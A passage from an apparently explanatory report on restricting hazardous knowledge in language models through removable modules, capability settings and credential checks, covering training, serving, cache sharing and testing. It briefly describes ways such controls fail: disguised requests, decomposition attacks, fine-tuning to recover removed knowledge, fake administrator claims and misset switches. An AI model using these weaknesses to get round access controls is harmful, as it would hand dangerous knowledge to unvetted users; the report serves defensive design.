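Here *B*ᵢ is the *i*th column of *B*, and *A*ᵢ is the *i*th row of *A*. Each term lets the layer respond to one more direction in its input. At the highest setting, the layer uses every term and the model has its full abilities. At a lower setting, the layer drops the last terms. The operator can change *g* for every request without altering the stored weights.

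Cutting terms from an ordinary model tends to make it behave erratically, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model at both the highest setting and a randomly chosen lower one in each step. In use, a monitor gathers signals about the request, a decision rule uses them to set *g*, and the model runs at that value. The rule can depend on the user's role as well as the text.

Unlike GRAM's switches, *g* does not correspond to particular subjects. The training loss rewards good prediction at both settings regardless of domain, so it does not push virology into the terms that are removed first. Rauba and colleagues report suppressing chosen capabilities with limited damage to others, which must depend on tasks differing in how much they need particular layers and terms. Such differences seem more likely between broad skills than between neighbouring subjects such as virology and immunology.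 An operator who sets *g* according to the text of a request also has the same problem as one who relies on a classifier, because a malicious user can make the request look harmless.

### Credentials and categories of knowledge

All these methods need a rule for deciding which users get which capabilities. Wybitul proposes that experts break each hazardous activity into pieces of knowledge and rate each piece by how often it is used for harmless work and how often for harmful work. For a dangerous pathogen, the pieces might be how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate the special equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This approach may not work for some hazards, if every piece is also essential to ordinary research.

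In Wybitul's example, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR fall into the category that requires only an identity check, which existing services offer for less than $2 per user. The system can also vary its response with the classifier's confidence. It might refuse a request that the classifier flags with high confidence, but answer one that it flags with low confidence and log it for review.

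Wybitul argues that a company loses nothing by offering verification to users it would otherwise refuse, provided the checks are strict enough. The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes largely do this. Stopping decomposition attacks is harder, because the company must also demand credentials for ordinary-looking questions that it now answers for anyone. Verification also links users' real names to sensitive questions, and it can exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

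Wybitul also sketches a way to replace the separate classifier with modules inside the model. The developer would first unlearn the restricted subjects, then train a new model to imitate the resulting model, using gradient routing to put each subject into its own expert module. The new model would learn to activate its virology module, for example, only when an answer needed it. An external program would detect that activation, check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing.

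This detector could be used to tell users which credential they lack, unlike GRAM's switches, which the developer sets in advance. It would also prevent one kind of attack, because a prompt that kept the virology module inactive to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge in it. Wybitul presents the design as entirely theoretical, and it works only for knowledge confined to the module. Answers drawn from knowledge elsewhere in the model would never trigger the check, and in GRAM's case that knowledge included a good deal about cybersecurity.

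## Engineering obstacles in training, post-training and serving

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described a product that uses removable modules, and the engineering may be part of the reason. Roland and colleagues expect that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Their experiments stop at pretraining. They didn't turn any of the models into an assistant or serve one to users, so most claims about those later stages are inferred from GRAM's design and from experience with similar systems.

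### Choosing the categories

With GRAM, a developer has to decide before training which subjects to restrict, because each one needs its own module and labelled text from the start, whereas a developer who relies on classifiers can add a subject after the model is finished.

The boundaries of a category determine what a vetted user receives. In the main experiments, the cybersecurity module also covered networking and operating systems, so a company that needed help with network design would also have to get what the module learned from papers on attacks. Separate modules for attack and defence would be more precise, but many security papers describe a flaw and its repair together. Narrower modules also have less text to learn from. In the experiments on children's stories, removing a topic became slightly less effective as the researchers divided the same amount of text among more topics.

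The training program decides which modules to run for a whole group of passages at once, so every passage in a group must have the same label. In the 800-million-parameter model, a group was 12 passages of 1,024 tokens each. A GRAM developer must therefore sort the text by label first, instead of shuffling it all together as in ordinary training. This was easy for Roland and colleagues because they labelled whole datasets. A commercial developer would also need a rule for documents that belong in two categories, such as a paper on the computer security of nuclear plants. The code could probably update two modules at once, since it updates all four on unlabelled text, but the experiments didn't include documents with two labels.

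Adding a restricted category later is hard if the model has already trained on the material. If a developer decides after release that toxicology should be restricted, and the core data included toxicology papers, that knowledge is spread through the core's weights, and adding a new module wouldn't remove it. The developer would have to use post-hoc unlearning, which is easy to reverse, or pretrain the model again. Splitting a category later is also hard. If one virology module holds both vaccine design and the ways viruses escape antibodies, the developer can't turn off one without the other.

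Material that the model has never seen is easier to add, because the developer can freeze the model and train another module beside it. Roland and colleagues did this with 100-million-parameter models when they added small MLPs to a finished core. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, did it with much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary trained router. They added 16 private experts to each of two late layers in Qwen, about 151 million weights in all, and trained only those weights on 16 million tokens of examples of a model using software tools. Checks before and after training confirmed that the original weights had not changed.

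The added experts helped on only some tasks. On one test of tool use, they raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, which the researchers kept sealed until the final run, the success rate was 15.0% without the private experts and 14.4% with them. This method can give vetted users extra capabilities, but it can't remove any of the original model's knowledge, and Huang and Singh don't claim that it does.

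### When one update combines several kinds of text

Each update to the weights of the 800-million-parameter model used 672 passages, too many for the eight graphics processors (GPUs) to handle at once. Each GPU therefore processed seven micro-batches of 12 passages, one after another, and the program added up the gradients before changing any weights. This technique is called gradient accumulation.

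Gradient accumulation causes a problem for GRAM because the micro-batches in one update may be meant for different weights. For example, one might contain virology text that should update only the virology module, and the next might contain web text that should update only the core. Both run through the core, so both produce gradients for its weights. The program keeps a single running total for each weight, so by the time it updates the core, the virology gradient is part of that total and can't be separated out. Separate optimisers can't solve this, because an optimiser can only apply the whole total or skip it.

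Modules have a similar problem. If a module runs on a micro-batch of general text that isn't meant to update it, the gradient from that text is still added to the module's accumulated gradient. Roland and colleagues consider this more harmful than restricted text updating the core. The core is large and learns from many of the restricted batches anyway, but restricted text makes up only 1% of the data, so gradients from general text can easily dilute what a module learns about its subject.

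The program could avoid mixing by updating the weights after every micro-batch, but it would lose the benefit of large batches. It could also fill each update with micro-batches that all have the same label and update the same weights. Roland and colleagues call this uniform accumulation, and in their comparison of model sizes they used it for every GRAM model below 5 billion parameters. Its drawback is that each update uses only one kind of text. For instance, the 200-million-parameter model used 216 passages per update, and its training data included about 10 million tokens of virology. If virology were sampled in proportion to its share of the data, it would fill only about 45 of the model's roughly 18,000 updates.

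Their solution, heterogeneous accumulation, mixes different kinds of text in one update but keeps their gradients separate. For each micro-batch, the program marks the groups of weights that may learn from it. Any other group used in the prediction runs on a detached copy of its weights. The copy has the same values, so the prediction is the same, and gradients still pass back through it to earlier layers. But the program treats the copied weights as constants and adds nothing to that group's running gradient total. At the end, each group's total contains only gradients from text meant for that group.

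Roland and colleagues compared the two kinds of accumulation at 200 million parameters, with restricted text appearing only in proportion to its share of the data. They trained only one model of each kind with each method, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Core, uniform | Core, heterogeneous | Retain, uniform | Retain, heterogeneous | Forget, uniform | Forget, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
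| Ordinary transformer, all data | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | – | – |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With heterogeneous accumulation, GRAM's retain score rises from 0.75 to 1.11 and its forget score hardly changes. This gives users who are allowed a module a much better one without giving anyone else more access to the restricted material.

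The researchers believe uniform accumulation hurt GRAM most because general text diluted the modules' updates, though they haven't confirmed this. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary transformer has no modules and its score on the restricted domains also fell to 0.76. Models may learn a rare subject better from a little text in each of many updates than from a lot in each of a few. That would also explain why the LoRA adapters lost less, since their training mixes restricted and core text in equal parts, so the subject is no longer rare.

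### The odd result at 5 billion parameters

The change in accumulation also explains why GRAM scored 1.51 on virology at 5 billion parameters with the module on, while filtering scored 1.01 and LoRA 1.05. In the smaller GRAM models from the same experiment, the researchers compensated for the weakness of uniform accumulation by showing restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data. At 5 billion parameters they switched to heterogeneous accumulation, which made the extra restricted text unnecessary, but they kept it and the score overshot.

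On the loss curve from the earlier example, with α at 0.1, a ratio of 1.51 means a loss about 4% below the baseline's. The ratio doesn't show that GRAM makes larger models unusually good at virology. Restricted text also filled a bit over 3% of the batches instead of 1%, which displaced a little general text. Roland and colleagues believe that a corrected run would match filtering on virology and do very slightly better on core data, but they haven't published one.

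The mistake affected only one of Roland and colleagues' models, but it would be expensive in a commercial run. They report that the gap between the two kinds of accumulation grows with the number of micro-batches per update, and larger models use larger batches. Their batches grew from 72 passages per update at 50 million parameters to 2,752 at 5 billion. They chose the batch sizes and learning rates by fitting curves to ordinary transformers with 50 million to 400 million parameters, then used the same values for GRAM. A frontier developer would have to extrapolate much further and might discover a badly chosen setting only after paying for the run.

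Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM only on dense transformers, in which every token uses all of the core's weights. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. A developer could place GRAM's modules beside the ordinary experts, but the router might learn to send virology text to the same few general experts each time. Those experts could then specialise in virology but would remain available to every user. This is only a possibility, since there seem to be no published tests of GRAM on such a model.

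### Turning the model into an assistant

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Roland and colleagues say this training could either reinforce or erode the separation between modules, and they list instruction-tuning a GRAM model as future work. No such experiment seems to have appeared since July 2026.

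Keeping the virology module on during this stage could let the core learn the virology stored in the module. For example, in a training conversation, a vaccine designer might ask which parts of a viral protein tolerate mutations, and the answer would list them. Any shared weights that train on that answer can learn those facts. The module may already predict much of the answer, which would leave less for the core to learn, but nobody has measured how much this helps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers with the module's help, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the core's weights can change, the reduced model can learn virology from answers the full model wrote.

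The recovery tests give some idea of how little text this might take. At 800 million parameters, fine-tuning on half a million tokens per removed domain raised GRAM's forget score from 0.54 to 0.63, according to Roland and colleagues' project page. The filtered models rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, so GRAM's core may have kept traces of the restricted domains that fine-tuning brought back. But the test was designed to teach the subject and could repeat the sample up to 200 times, whereas in ordinary post-training virology would be a small part of a varied mixture.

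Post-training with the module off prevents the module's knowledge from reaching the core at this stage, although the developer must still keep virology out of the training conversations. But the module might not work properly afterwards. In pretraining, it learned to add its output to that of a particular core, which post-training then changes. The module has also never run on a conversation. A vaccine laboratory that switched it on might get a model that knows virology but continues a question in the style of a research paper instead of answering it. And if the core has learned to refuse virology questions, it may keep refusing them with the module on.

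The developer could try to avoid both problems by continuing to route gradients. Conversations about virology would mainly update the virology module, and some general conversations would run with a random module on, as in pretraining. Ward and colleagues showed with GRAFT that routing can work during reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, though they added new neurons to a frozen model and removed cheating rather than knowledge. The developer could instead finish training the core as an assistant, freeze it, and train each module on conversations in its subject. Either way, somebody has to label the conversations, and a request for help with a grant proposal on a virus may be harder to classify than a published paper.

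The reduced model also has to handle questions about the missing subjects. It might make up an answer about virology as fluently as the small story model wrote about robots with its alien module off. The developer would want it to tell an anonymous user that it lacks the knowledge, or explain how to apply for access, but to answer the same question for the laboratory. The shared weights would have to learn both responses and produce the right one for the modules that are on. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did learn to decline questions on a missing subject, but they didn't have to answer the same questions in another configuration.

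### Storing one model and serving many users

GRAM takes much less storage than a set of separate filtered models. The ordinary model has about 800 million weights and each of the four modules adds 49.2 million, for a total of about 997 million. Sixteen filtered models, one for each combination of the four restricted domains, would have 16 × 800 million weights, or 12.8 billion. At two bytes per weight, GRAM would take about 2 gigabytes and the filtered models would take 25.6.

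This overstates the saving for a developer that offers only five profiles, for which filtering would need 4 billion weights. A popular service already runs many copies of its model and could assign some to a busy profile at little extra cost. Separate models are most wasteful for profiles that few people use, because each needs hardware that is idle much of the time.

With one shared model, requests from different users can share a GPU. Generating a token requires reading the model's weights from memory, and the server can use the same read for many requests if it processes them as a batch. Requests to separate models can't be batched together. With GRAM, requests from the vaccine laboratory and from anonymous users can run through the core together, and the server needs the virology module's output only for the laboratory's requests. The simplest program would compute every module for every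 request and multiply the unwanted outputs by zero. With four modules, each a tenth as wide as the core MLP, this would add 40% to the MLP computation. Running each module only on the requests that need it is more efficient.

Engineers have already solved a similar problem for LoRA adapters. Early systems handled each request's adapter in a separate operation, which left much of the GPU unused, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) computes the base model's part for the whole batch at once, then adds each request's adapter output with specialised code. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies those it needs to the GPU, where they share one pool of memory with the data stored for ongoing requests.

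On a single GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model, S-LoRA handled 7.48 requests per second with 5 adapters and 6.71 with 2,000. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the model yielded 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. A developer with a handful of GRAM modules would need far fewer components and could probably keep them all on the GPU.

But GRAM's modules are larger relative to the model. Sheng and colleagues tested adapters with ranks of 8 to 64 on models whose layers represent each token with at least 4,096 numbers. An adapter the size of a GRAM module has a rank of about 128 in a model with only 1,600 numbers per token, so it would slow the server more than S-LoRA's adapters did. Existing software would also need changes, because a GRAM module applies a nonlinear function between its two tables of weights and a LoRA adapter doesn't. The developer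 might avoid these changes by giving the modules the same structure as LoRA adapters, which made little difference to the results at 100 million parameters.

### Why different profiles can't share cached prompts

Servers also save work by storing what they have already computed. In each attention layer, the model turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The server keeps these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. If many requests start with the same text, such as a developer's standing instructions, the server can also use prefix caching, which means computing the keys and values for that text once and reusing them across requests.

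Modules interfere with reusing cached data across profiles because they change the inputs to later layers. With GRAM, only the first layer's keys and values would be the same for every profile, since that layer's attention comes before any module. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same effect with LoRA adapters, where the same text can produce different cached data depending on the adapter. The widely used serving program vLLM therefore includes the adapter's identity in the identifier it uses to look up cached text, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). A GRAM server could do the same with the user's profile.

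The server would then need a separate cached copy of the standing instructions for each profile. For the 800-million-parameter model, a 1,024-token cache takes up about 39 megabytes at two bytes per number, so copies for 16 profiles would take up about 630 megabytes, nearly a third as much as the model. *ForkKV* (2026) reports that such duplicates quickly fill a GPU's memory when many agents with different adapters work on the same text, and that the server then handles far fewer requests.

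Several methods reduce the duplication for LoRA. *LRAgent* (2026) splits the cached values into a large part that all adapters share and a small part for each adapter, and shares the keys outright because they are nearly the same across adapters. This saves memory, but the shared part is only approximately right for each adapter. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests how well ordinary adapters work with the base model's cache, and calls its answer "qualified". Activated LoRA adapters take effect only from a certain point in the text. The cache for the text before that point comes from the base model, so all users can share it exactly.

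These methods aim for speed, but access control also requires that a cache not carry a module's output to users who lack access to that module. If the server processes a text with the virology module on, the cached numbers contain some of the module's output. An anonymous user whose request reused them could benefit from the module even with it turned off. Splitting the cache wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the shared part may also come from layers that received the module's output. The server could safely cache the standing instructions with all modules off and use that copy for every profile, though vetted users might then get slightly worse answers. If a user's access changed mid-conversation, the server would have to discard the cache and process the conversation again.

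### A switch in the wrong position

A software mistake could give an anonymous user the virology module. The user would then have everything the module holds without a jailbreak, and probably nothing in the answer would reveal the error. The opposite mistake, denying a laboratory a capability it is entitled to, is inconvenient but much less dangerous. The system should therefore leave every module off unless it receives clear permission to turn one on.

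Huang and Singh built and tested a switch of this kind for their private experts. The server checks the user's permission separately from the prompt, so writing "I am an administrator" has no effect. It turns on the private experts only if the permission record contains the logical value "true", and it treats a missing record or the word "true" stored as text as a refusal. The server hides forbidden experts before the router chooses, so the router can't select them. It also labels each cache with the permission in force when it was created and doesn't reuse it under a different one.

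The tests covered 64 scenarios, including false claims of authority, damaged permission records, and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the server should have refused access. For comparison, a similar switch was tested on an ordinary LoRA adapter. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times with access denied, compared with about 2.9 million times with access allowed. This was only one implementation, and others may switch adapters off reliably. Still, the result shows that an operator should check which weights actually ran, because some can run even when access is denied.

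Comparing answers is not a reliable check either. In one set of tests, answers with access denied differed from the original model's on 99 of 100 prompts, even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh note that small numerical differences can arise when a server groups requests differently. An operator would need to record which modules ran for each request, and that record is sensitive because it shows who has access to what.

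The guarantee also depends on all the software around the model. Someone who took over the identity service, the cache manager or the code that sets the switches could turn on any module. Huang and Singh tested only one level of private access and did not test a service spread over many machines. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the virology module only on servers reserved for vetted users, so that a wrong setting elsewhere could not turn it on. But vetted and anonymous users could then no longer share batches, and the reserved servers might often be underused.

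### Testing every profile

A developer must test a model before release for general ability, dangerous knowledge and resistance to attack. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share weights, so one set of tests can measure the knowledge in both, and only their safeguards need separate testing. With GRAM, however, each profile contains different knowledge and may behave differently. Roland and colleagues published results for only six of their model's 16 profiles.

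The developer probably needs to test combinations of modules as well as each module alone, since GRAM seemed to get slightly worse at general text with all four modules on. Combinations could also create safety problems that single-module tests would miss, if two subjects together make a task possible that neither does alone. As a compromise, the developer could test the core alone, each module, every pair and the full set. With ten modules, that is 57 of the 1,024 possible profiles, and it could still miss problems that occur only with three or more modules. It would be simpler to offer only the few profiles that customers need and have the server reject all others. Partial settings, such as a virology module at half strength, would each need their own tests.

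The profile for anonymous users needs the most thorough safety testing. If the developer sells fine-tuning or plans to release the weights, this testing needs to include attempts to recover the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. For the other profiles, the developer also has to check that the modules are useful. Huang and Singh's private experts worked as designed in every access test but improved only some kinds of tool use. A laboratory could therefore pass vetting, receive the virology module and still find that it doesn't help with its experiments.
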